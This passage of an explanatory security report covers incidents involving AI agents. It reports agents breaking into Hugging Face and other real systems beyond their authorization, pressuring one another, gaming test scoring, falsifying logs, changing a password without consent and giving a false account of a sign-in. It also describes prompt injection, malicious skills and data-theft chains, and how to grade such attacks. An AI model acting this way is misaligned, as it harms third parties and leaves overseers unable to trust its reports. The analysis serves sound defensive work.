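Salesforce also disconnected Drift from the messaging service Slack and the marketing service Pardot as a precaution. These primary statements therefore establish access to data in only two services, Salesforce and Google Workspace mail. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised, but this advice is not evidence that the attackers used every token.

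The number of victims is less certain:

- Larsen told CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that Google knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organizations.
- Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers" in the same article.
- Cloudflare (2025), an internet-services company and itself a victim, wrote that the attack affected hundreds of organizations.
- By September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed an impact, according to The Hacker News (2025).

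Salesloft's statements do not include a total number of affected organizations. "Hundreds" is the best-supported estimate, because a victim and Google's investigators both indicated that scale and it could still be a small share of Salesforce's customers. The figure of 700 may include organizations from which the attackers took nothing.

Cloudflare reported that it learned of the attack only on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. The attackers had first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several sessions learning how it stored support requests. On 17 August they copied the text of those requests in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare was able to reconstruct the theft from other logs.

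The stolen text was valuable because customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the data and replaced them all, but saw no suspicious use of them. When CyberScoop published its article, Google's incident-response firm Mandiant had also seen no further use of stolen credentials in its investigations, although a thief could have waited or used them somewhere Mandiant wasn't looking.

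The attackers used Drift's tokens directly, so neither a model that resisted every planted instruction nor an approval prompt in the chat would have stopped the theft. Drift is an AI agent, but some headlines that linked the theft to one were misleading about the method. Restricting the tokens to Drift's own network addresses might have helped, since the attackers logged in from elsewhere. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions, though they would offer less protection against an attacker who could send requests from inside the vendor's systems.

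Vendors of more capable agents hold the same kind of tokens, often for more services, so the Drift breach is the clearest real example of the mass-compromise scenario.

### OpenClaw: demonstrations and real attacks

Reports about OpenClaw often mix researchers' demonstrations with criminal activity. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organization, investigated four cases from January and February 2026, and all four came from researchers. MITRE rates some of the techniques in these cases as already used by real attackers, but the rating refers to attacks anywhere, not to these four cases. Attackers did, however, use malicious skills, which are add-ons that users install from the ClawHub marketplace.

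| Case | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels, January | A researcher found hundreds open to the internet, read stored credentials and ran commands through the agent | Finding on exposed systems |
| Poisoned skill, January | Researchers hid an instruction in a skill that could run code on a user's computer | Demonstration |
| Takeover through a link, February | A researcher showed that one click could change the agent's settings and give control of the host computer | Demonstration |
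| Control through a web page, February | The security firm HiddenLayer planted lasting instructions that let an outsider keep sending commands | Demonstration |
| ClawHavoc skills, early 2026 | Attackers published hundreds of malicious skills | Observed attack |
| Five later skills, February to May | Publishers used skills to spread malware or make money from users' agents | Observed attack |

Later scans found many more exposed panels. The security company Bitsight counted over 30,000 exposed OpenClaw installations between 27 January and 8 February, according to Securonix. Another company, SecurityScorecard, counted 40,214 and judged that an attacker could run commands remotely on 15,200 of them. Both companies counted installations that were open or weakly protected, and neither figure shows how many installations an attacker entered.

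Download counts are also a poor measure of the number of victims. In the poisoned-skill demonstration, the researchers exploited weaknesses in the marketplace's software to make their skill look trustworthy, and it reached over 4,000 downloads within an hour.

ClawHavoc is Koi Security's name for a wave of 341 malicious skills. According to Unit 42, the attackers typically claimed that a skill needed other software to run, then directed the agent or the user to a command that fetched malware. On Apple computers, the malware was often a program that steals stored passwords. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* describes attackers who registered as developers, uploaded skills in bulk and tricked people into running the malware.

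Some of these attacks are ordinary malware in a new form, with the agent serving mainly to lure a user into copying a command into her own computer. If the agent runs the command itself, however, the attacker is using the authority the user delegated to the agent, and the user may see only that a new skill is being set up.

Unit 42 also cites a finding by the company Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analysed in OpenClaw's first weeks carried malicious payloads. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 37,200 published skills by 26 March. Applying the 17% to that total would be a mistake, because attackers uploaded in bulk during the early weeks and ClawHub removed or flagged the skills from those campaigns. A malicious skill may also have had no users.

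After these discoveries, ClawHub began to scan new skills. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that remained available between February and May. Two delivered password-stealing malware to people who wanted help with financial charts. A third contained so much filler that some scanners would skip it because of its size.

The remaining two used the agent's ordinary abilities to make money. One, called money-radar, was presented as an adviser on banks, brokers and currency exchanges. The agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering a financial question, and always use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the list after installation. A user would receive what looked like her own assistant's advice, without knowing that someone earned a commission from it.

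The other skill, letssendit, told agents to pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet. The publisher could buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and later sell it to outside buyers who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. This is close to the unauthorized-payment scenario, though the user may have installed the skill so that her agent would trade.

Unit 42 inspected the skills and their instructions, which are good evidence of the publishers' aims. It doesn't report how many people installed the skills or how much anyone lost. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

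### Verified losses to ordinary users

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case from June to December 2026 in which an outside attacker took over an ordinary user's agent and caused a verified loss. OpenAI's own agents carried out the best-known intrusion of those months, at Hugging Face in July. The October reports about bank accounts did not identify any customer who lost money because of a planted instruction.

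In the earlier cases, no individual is known to have lost data because an attacker manipulated a model. Cline's users received unwanted software, but Cline reported no stolen data. Salesloft's customers did lose data, but they were organizations, and nobody had manipulated a model. The malicious OpenClaw skills targeted ordinary users and may well have harmed some, but the published investigations don't identify any individual victims.

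Cline is also unusually easy to investigate because the project did most of its work in public. Khan could examine its release jobs, Bargury could recover a deleted issue, and anyone could compare the altered package with the previous one. If a planted email made the shopkeeper's agent forward a bank statement, the evidence would be in her mailbox and in the logs of her mail provider and the agent's vendor. An outside researcher could see this evidence only if she noticed the theft and shared her records, or if one of the companies published its own.

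## Incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions

The Cline and Drift incidents each began with an attacker, but in 2026 AI companies also disclosed cases in which agents entered other organizations' systems without an outsider steering them. By May, METR had counted 44 cases of agents acting against their users' wishes, and the most serious case happened after that count. The best-documented cases come from developers' own tests, in which the testers and the owners of the systems didn't know what the agents were doing. The few cases from consumer products are closer to the shopkeeper's situation, but there is much less evidence for them.

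### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each had to exploit a flaw in a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI had authorized attacks on that software, but not on anyone else's systems.

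OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but this failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

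Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

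In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were trying to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The later account is probably better because it draws on far more of the agents' records.

Some agents recognized that they were going beyond the task. One described the use of a leaked credential at Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but stayed focused on the goal. Another hesitated over whether this was authorized, and a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents could manipulate each other. The message resembles indirect prompt injection, although no outsider wrote it.

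This influence also makes it hard to estimate from the incident how likely a single agent would be to attack a stranger's system on its own. The 700 agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but they didn't make their decisions independently.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

Accounts of the incident give different dates because they count from different events. *AI agents are going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, for example, dates the attack to 8–13 July. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, but OpenAI's report places the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

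| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds a compromised internal service and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
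| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown party |
| 19 July | A new alert starts OpenAI's investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The alert that led to the discovery came 11 days after the renewed internet access, and OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face nine days after the first production compromise. OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs almost eight weeks before the alert. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* also lists a New York Times report that two employees had warned top executives months earlier.

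The intrusion itself is beyond reasonable doubt because the two companies' records match. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server name and the same outside account in its own investigation.

The agents' own logs are less dependable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. No agent in METR's earlier collection had effectively erased the evidence from its logs, so this change is worrying for anyone who plans to rely on agents' logs. A firm would need at least one record that the agent cannot alter, such as the mail provider's log of sent messages.

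Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days. They were unpaid but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI set the scope of their review and could redact non-public information. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They did not check OpenAI's account of when its staff noticed what, so most of the timeline above relies on that account. In September, outside researchers at Parse published their own reconstruction of the attack. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI called it consistent with activity already under investigation.

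### Four more accounts and over 100 notices

During the same incident, OpenAI's agents found credentials that people had accidentally left exposed on the internet and used them on other services. OpenAI's update of 28 July lists four accounts on four services. The agents used one account to relay traffic and prepare attacks, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two.

Gulf News' *Experimental AI agent used exposed credentials to access additional online accounts* cites a Reuters report that one affected account belonged to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the customer's application required no login, so exposed credentials may not explain that case.

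The owners of these accounts had not connected an agent to anything, so no approval setting could have protected them. They could have prevented this only by finding and revoking the exposed credentials beforehand.

OpenAI then began to search its records for similar behaviour. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organizations, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. Tom's Guide reports that an update one day earlier had mentioned only "dozens".

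OpenAI sends a notice if a model bypassed an organization's security controls without authorization or affected the availability of its services, and says it also does so when in doubt. Some notices concern agents that posted unwanted material on websites. The figure of 100 is therefore not a count of break-ins, and OpenAI stresses that a notice doesn't mean an agent saw private information or compromised a system.

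OpenAI expects to find more cases as it works backwards month by month through about 50 petabytes of records. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reported on 1 October that the Hugging Face case was still the most severe OpenAI had identified.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a public German wiki, as a message board. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent directed the others to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers who studied it concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found out.

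OpenAI apparently did not disclose the episode. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's reply that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, as a research question for publications such as system cards. It followed its security procedures for Hugging Face because the agents had affected the security of other parties. This explains why OpenAI handled the two incidents differently, but it did little to help the moderators who had to clean up after the uninvited agents.

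The AI Incident Database lists another case from September, in which OpenAI agents "reportedly" posted images from ChatGPT users to outside hosts in 53 instances. Zahn writes that the agents under review came from OpenAI's research environment, not from ChatGPT. If these agents did too, the users had no agent session of their own in which they could have noticed the leak.

### Australian government statistics

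The agents at Hugging Face had orders to hack something, but in June 2026 OpenAI's models also exceeded their instructions while researching public statistics. One of their tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to Zahn, the models accessed websites of four Australian public bodies in ways that OpenAI admits "they were not authorised to". One site was the statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

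Mint reports that a model had trouble finding the information and then accessed non-public parts of the service. Mint dates the case to September, but that is when OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI's review found the activity in mid-August, and the company notified the four bodies between 10 and 24 September, at least ten weeks after the activity happened.

OpenAI says, based on a review of its own logs, that the models accessed no individual patient, medical or crime records. The company has offered the Australian authorities credits from a fund and set up a taskforce to make recommendations by the end of the year.

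The harm seems to have been small, but the case is more relevant to ordinary users than the one at Hugging Face. An employee could easily give an agent the same task and receive a table of spending figures. She could not tell from correct figures that the agent had bypassed an access control to get them.

### Intrusions during other developers' tests

Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also got into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The three developers blame the test setup, which left the models connected to the internet by mistake.

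In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. In one of them, the testers had given Opus 4.7 an invented company as its target, but the name matched a real company's web domain. Mint reports a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in a September review. In May, a Google Gemini model used public information and guessed passwords to enter the systems of three companies. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. Meta has not named that company or explained what the model changed.

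These cases differ from the attack on Hugging Face, where some agents recorded that their target was outside the task. If the target name a tester provides leads to a real company, a model that attacks that company is following its instructions, and much of the fault lies with the tester. Meta says that its model did not escape from a sandbox, but the model did change a real company's systems without that company's consent.

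The four developers' reports are not fully independent. Tom's Guide traces the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases to tests run with the same outside firm, Irregular. OpenAI says Irregular notified it of another incident, involving OpenAI's models, on 29 July. A few setup errors at one firm could therefore account for several of the cases, so they are weak evidence that models from every developer tend to break out of tests.

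Unlike the companies' reports, UK AISI's results from runs on the live internet include a count of all the attempts. Kumari reports in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of cybersecurity challenges. The models included Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents tried to deceive or target real people, and some tried to plant malicious code. The runs caused no lasting harm.

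Ten in 122 is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 14% if the runs were independent. The rate comes from agents that had been told to hack, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would exceed its instructions when managing a calendar.

AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection. That figure isn't comparable with the 11 days at OpenAI, which are counted from when the agents regained internet access.

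### Consumer agents: Hatch, Muse and Instinct

Hatch is Meta's internal name for a consumer agent that can manage an inbox, shop and book restaurants. In August 2026 a Meta employee testing it reported that it had accessed Gmail and then changed the password of an account on a health-tracking website without the employee's consent. Kumari attributes this to The Information, which also reported that Hatch had sent an email without permission, moved travel points into a hotel account, revealed a password stored in a test mailbox and directed an employee to place an order on a scam website.

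The password change required the same kind of access as the account-takeover scenario, but no attacker was involved. It is unclear from the press account whether Hatch used a reset email, but Meta's reported remedies suggest that it did. The company built a vault for password-reset links and login codes, and a "hard gate" that makes Hatch stop and ask before sensitive actions. The gate should prevent many such mistakes if Meta's list of sensitive actions is complete.

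In September, the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling a keyboard with the help of Muse, a Meta agent that some customers have connected to their bank accounts. Mint reports that Muse accepted a $600 offer and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb later realized that he had chosen "Always" on a permission prompt, but he had expected Muse to ask him before accepting an offer.

Meta replied that Muse had not breached any privacy controls, and promised to make the prompt clearer. Muse acted within the setting, so by Meta's rules this was not overreach, but Robb had approved something he didn't understand. The user studies suggest that his mistake is common. Many people would see a difference between letting an agent answer buyers and letting it close a sale, but a single "Always" button doesn't distinguish between them.

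Business Insider reported that another agent, Instinct, took a login code from a user's email and then gave a false account of how it had signed in. The false account is more troubling than the use of the code, because a user could detect it only by checking her mailbox and the website's sign-in record.

Like the banks' reports of agents acting on their own, these cases can't show how common such behaviour is.

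| Case | What the agent was allowed to do | What it did | Who was unaware | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Attack the test's own software | Broke into a real company's systems | OpenAI's security staff, until 19–20 July | OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues; records from both companies match |
| Australian websites | Research public statistics | Used access it had no permission for | The public bodies, until September | OpenAI's review of its own logs |
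| Anthropic, Google and Meta tests | Attack test targets | Entered real companies' systems | Testers and the companies affected | Developers' own statements |
| AISI runs | Solve hacking challenges online | Took unsanctioned actions in 10 runs | Testers, until monitoring raised an alarm | AISI's monitoring, as OpenAI describes it |
| Hatch | Use Gmail in a staff test | Changed a password on another site | The employee, when it happened | The Information, as Kumari relays it; no published log |
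| Muse | Act without asking, under "Always" | Accepted an offer and shared an address | Robb, who misread the setting | Robb's account and Meta's reply, in Mint |
| Instinct | Use the user's mail | Took a login code and misreported the sign-in | The user, who got a false explanation | Business Insider |

Meta says Muse keeps an audit trail, so the logs could probably settle a dispute like Robb's. In the other consumer cases, the public has only press reports.

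### From test agents to products

OpenAI gives several reasons why its products would not behave as its agents did in July. The agents ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI's products have. An internal prototype model, which OpenAI never planned to release, carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI also says that its production safeguards would have recognized the activity as unsafe. This is plausible, since an assistant breaking into a company's servers would be conspicuous, but it is OpenAI's own judgement after the event.

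The tasks were also unusual. OpenAI asked the agents to hack, gave many of them problems that may have had no solution, and let them reason for a very long time. The shopkeeper's requests are rarely like this, but an ordinary request can still be impossible. If the invoice she wants paid was never sent, for instance, a persistent agent might look for it in places she didn't mean it to search.

OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the prototype rewarded attempts to probe hidden files and system settings, and that these attempts became more frequent during the run. It thinks this may have been a factor in the attack. Because the tendency depends partly on how the developer trained the model, customers can't assume that another model has it. But developers also want their agents to be persistent, because users don't like an agent that gives up at the first obstacle.

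GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, also took part in the test, with reduced safeguards. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face machine, and another copied private data into a public dataset. These agents differ from a customer's mostly in their safeguards, which can fail or be missing. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and whoever runs an open-source model decides which safeguards to use.

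OpenAI now monitors the reasoning and actions of deployed agents and can stop a conversation that looks dangerous. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI warns that this monitoring can miss problems and advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions. The monitoring also runs alongside the agent's work without pausing each step, so a payment could go through before the monitor stops the conversation.

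The developers' main remedy is to isolate their tests better, with tighter sandboxes and less internet access. Anthropic has also set explicit boundaries for its tests and added monitoring that can intervene while they run. A consumer agent can't be isolated this way, because it has to reach its user's mail and other people's websites to be useful. Hatch changed a password without having to break out of anything. Meta runs Muse on a separate virtual machine and uses another system to control its internet access, but neither measure would have stopped the keyboard sale, because Robb's setting allowed it.

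## How to tell a demonstrated attack from a speculative one

The shopkeeper can't guard against every attack she reads about, so she needs to judge which ones could happen to her. Several security organizations publish ratings or lists that could help, but these measure different things. An attack can rank high on one and be missing from another, and neither result shows whether it would work on her mailbox.

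### What the existing scales grade

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, which it calls techniques. Since September 2025 each technique has had a maturity grade, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the grades as follows:

- feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting;
- demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system;
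- realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

The evidence for a technique's maturity grade can come from any product, as it did in MITRE's OpenClaw investigation. That investigation also used maturity as a stand-in for likelihood. Maturity is a rough measure of likelihood at best, because one theft is enough to make a technique "realized" and doesn't show how soon there will be another.

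Grades can also go out of date. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so anyone who quotes a grade should give its date. MITRE wrote the September 2025 techniques for agents with Zenity, which knows these attacks well but also sells protection against them.

MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers attacks on computer systems in general and has a stricter rule. According to MITRE's *Contribute*, it includes only behaviour observed in real intrusions. It excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept and methods that only red teams have used. ShadowLeak would therefore not qualify on its own, even though it worked on a commercial product. ATT&CK can also omit real attacks, because MITRE prioritises common behaviour with clear public references and updates the catalogue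 only about every six months.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades individual flaws in software from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, comes from a non-profit that supports security response teams. One component of the score, exploit maturity, has four values:

- Attacked: someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or a tool exists that makes attacks easier;
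- Proof-of-Concept: working attack code is public, but there are no known attacks or such tools;
- Unreported: there is no known public code, attack or tool;
- Not Defined: there is no reliable information.

In version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a flaw's exploit maturity is "Not Defined" by default, and the calculation treats this as "Attacked" even if nobody is known to have attacked the flaw. Software makers usually publish only a base score and leave each customer to add what it knows about real attacks, so a high published score may reflect this cautious default. The scoring rules also assume that the attacker knows everything about the flaw, so the score doesn't measure how hard the flaw was to find.

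The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, which federal agencies must fix by set deadlines. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains the criteria for inclusion, which CISA (2022) announced in June of that year. A flaw needs an official identification number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Exploitation includes failed attempts and attacks on honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract attackers), but not scanning, research or proofs of concept.

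These criteria suit ordinary software better than agents. EchoLeak had a CVE number and a fix but no known exploitation. In the Drift breach, attackers used valid tokens, so customers had no flaw with a CVE number to fix in their own software. The attacks on Claude in Chrome may never meet the criteria, since Anthropic classed them as informative and had announced no fix. CISA also defines exploitation as the execution of malicious code, which poorly describes an email in ordinary prose that causes an agent to forward a file.

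| Scale | What it grades | Evidence for the highest grade or a listing | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS maturity | A technique | Use by a real attacker against an AI system | How often, and on which other products |
| ATT&CK | A technique | Behaviour observed in real intrusions | Whether attacks outside the catalogue work |
| CVSS exploit maturity | A flaw | A reported attack or an available tool | Whether any attack succeeded |
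| CISA's catalogue | A flaw | Reliable evidence of an attempt or a success | Whether the attacker obtained anything |

None of these scales grades an entire event or measures whether a user would notice it, so anyone interested in hidden attacks has to read the graded case itself. ATLAS does also publish case studies that describe events.

### Why demonstrated steps don't make a demonstrated chain

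Separate tests of each step in an attack don't demonstrate the whole attack. Suppose researchers have shown that a planted email can get past a filter, that an agent can follow the email's instructions, and that an agent can search private mail and send data out. Each test may have used a different product, and a control in one product may block the attack.

Some steps of an attack may not be possible in the same session. Testing ChatGPT's memory and mail access separately would not have shown that OpenAI had blocked using them together, or that Radware's ZombieAgent attack got around the block.

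Probabilities are just as hard to combine. If a chain has five steps and each succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five succeed is

$$0.5^5 = 0.03125$$

or about 3%. If the steps depend on each other, the correct calculation uses the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded:

$$P = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_5 \mid A_1,\ldots,A_4)$$

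The result can then be far from 3%, even if every step still has an average success rate of 50%.

| Relationship between the steps | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent | 3% |
| Half of all agents fail to stop each step 90% of the time, the other half 10% | 30% |
| Once the first step succeeds, each later step succeeds 90% of the time | 33% |
| All steps succeed or fail together | 50% |
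| Two of the steps can't happen in the same session | 0% |

The steps of an attack on an agent probably tend to succeed together. A model that has treated a planted email as part of its task may follow all of its instructions, and an owner who has turned off one approval prompt may have turned off the rest. But success at one step can also make a later step harder. For instance, the more mail an agent collects, the more likely a monitor is to stop it before it sends anything.

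If separate tests give success rates *p*₁ to *pₙ* under comparable conditions, and nothing is known about how the steps depend on each other, the success rate *P* of the chain can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i-(n-1)\right)\ \le\ P\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 50% of the time when tested separately, the complete attack could succeed anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time, depending on how often the steps succeed together. A few dozen trials of the complete attack would therefore be more useful than thousands of trials of its parts.

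### A procedure for grading a reported attack

The following procedure uses ATLAS's three grades but applies them to the whole attack as well as to its parts.

1. **Write out the chain.** Start with how the attacker reaches the agent and end with the harm. Include the approval prompts and the point at which the user could notice. A step with no evidence stays on the list as a gap.

2. **Grade each step, then the whole.** The whole attack is demonstrated only if someone ran it from start to finish on a realistic system, and realized only if an attacker did. Its grade can't be higher than that of its weakest step. For a real incident, keep confirmed steps apart from probable ones, as with the route by which Cline's npm token was stolen.

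3. **Check the product, version, settings and scopes.** A test on default settings applies to more users than a test on an agent the researchers built. One ATLAS case concerns a customer-service agent in Copilot Studio. According to PromptRiskDB's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, Zenity built the agent itself and modelled it on one made by the consulting firm McKinsey.

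4. **Ask what the attacker knew and how many tries were made.** Researchers who attack their own account can watch the agent fail and rewrite the text. A success rate should come with the number of trials and the earlier failures.

5. **Check whether anyone measured unawareness.** An answer with no trace of the attack is good evidence of concealment, but only a study with people can show how many would miss it. In another ATLAS exercise, Backslash Security used a web page to make Cursor attempt to send out credentials, but Cursor asked the user before it ran the command. The case supports the grade for exfiltration but isn't an example of a hidden attack.

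6. **Look for replication, a fix and the reporter's interests.** Confirmation by the vendor is strong evidence that the flaw existed. A fix usually means that the published version no longer works, so the next question is whether anyone has tried to get around it.

7. **Match the conditions to the deployment.** Compare the connectors, permissions and approval settings in the test with those of the agent in question. If they differ, decide whether the difference would break the chain.

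A description of a demonstrated attack should state the conditions under which it worked. ShadowLeak, for example, could be described as "demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research with Gmail and web search, before the August 2025 fix, using text that researchers had refined". This is less memorable than "ChatGPT leaks your email", but readers can compare it with their own settings.

### What follows from zero known cases

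For many attacks in step 2, the search for real incidents finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on how many chances there were to see one. If each session has a probability *p* of an incident, the chance of *n* sessions without any is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an approximate upper limit for *p*, at the 95% confidence level:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, when *n* is above 30. If a firm has had 3,000 agent sessions without a leak, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At 100 sessions a day, that would be one leak about every ten days.

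The rule assumes that someone would have noticed every leak. If people detect only a share *d* of incidents, the upper limit becomes

$$r_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n \times d}$$

In the study by Li and colleagues, 8.6% of participants given the weakest warning noticed anything unusual. If the firm relied on employees to report leaks, and they noticed 8.6% of them, the upper limit on the leak rate after 3,000 sessions with no reported leaks would rise from 0.1% to about 1.2%. If nobody could detect a leak, the lack of reports would give no upper limit.

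O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability. A thousand copies of one planted email, sent to the same model, are closer to one trial than to a thousand. The probability also changes when an attacker adapts and finds more effective wording. Even if ShadowLeak had never succeeded against OpenAI's users after the repair, that record would have meant little once Radware found a way around the repair.

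If a firm has recorded no incidents, that may be because nobody attacked its agent. In that case, the record is evidence that harm was rare during that period, but not that the agent can resist attacks. The firm could test this by planting harmless instructions in its own email and counting how often the agent follows them.

Adding upper limits together also gives a misleadingly high total. Suppose a firm tests five routes for a leak 100 times each and finds none. The limit for each route is 3%, and the five limits add up to 15%. But analysing all five sets of tests together gives a limit of only about 3% for the sum of the five rates, because five routes with leak rates near their limits would be unlikely to produce no leaks at all. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way when decision-makers combine such limits.

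For the same reason, an upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately cautious figure can lead to worse decisions later, and recommends using all the available information. For an agent, that information would include laboratory results, attacks on the same product and the vendor's logs, each weighted by how closely it matches the firm's own setup.

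### Grading the silent copying of a mailbox

In this scenario, a stranger sends the shopkeeper an email, and her agent copies private mail to him without her noticing.

| Step | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The planted email reaches the agent | EchoLeak got past Microsoft's detector | Demonstrated |
| The agent follows it | EchoLeak and ShadowLeak | Demonstrated |
| The agent collects private data | ShadowLeak took a name and address from another email | Demonstrated |
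| The data leaves through a tool | Theft through a false Postmark connector | Realized |
| The user notices nothing | ShadowLeak left no sign on the screen; Li and colleagues tested people in a simulated workspace | Demonstrated, but not measured with users of the attacked products |
| Whole chain | EchoLeak and ShadowLeak | Demonstrated |

The label "realized" in the fourth row could mislead a reader who relies on it alone. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers both attacks that use a planted instruction to misuse a legitimate tool and attacks that use a malicious tool. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry lists five cases. Four are researchers' exercises, and the only incident, from September 2025, involved a malicious tool.

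The tool claimed to connect agents to Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. PromptRiskDB's *Poisoned Postmark MCP Server Email Exfiltration* sets out how the theft worked:

1. Postmark had not registered the name "postmark-mcp" on npm, so the attacker took it.
2. He published a working connector and waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week.
3. In version 1.0.16, he added his own address as a hidden recipient (BCC) of every email the connector sent.
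4. Companies that updated the connector and kept using it sent him copies of their mail.

The connector's own code added the extra recipient, so an approval prompt showing the agent's request would probably not have included it. The agent could truthfully report that it had sent the message. Using a model that resisted every planted instruction would not have prevented the attack.

In the real attack, a corrupted connector silently copied only outgoing mail. The attacker did not get old messages or incoming login codes, and the number of victims is not in the record. The shopkeeper should therefore grade the two risks separately: "demonstrated" for copying her mailbox through a planted email, and "realized" for copying her outgoing mail through a corrupted connector. She can reduce the connector risk by checking who publishes a connector before she installs it, though this wouldn't help if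 someone stole an honest publisher's account.

The next step is to compare the evidence with her agent. Her setup resembles the one in ShadowLeak if she has connected Gmail and allowed web access. Microsoft and OpenAI have fixed the published attacks, and newer models resist planted instructions better. But Radware later succeeded against ChatGPT again, so the fix may not last. The most precise description the public evidence allows is probably "demonstrated on earlier versions, current resistance uncertain."

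### Grading an attack that spreads between agents

In this scenario, a planted message makes one person's agent send the same instructions to other people's agents, which do the same.

| Step | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| An agent follows a planted message | Several attacks on live products | Demonstrated |
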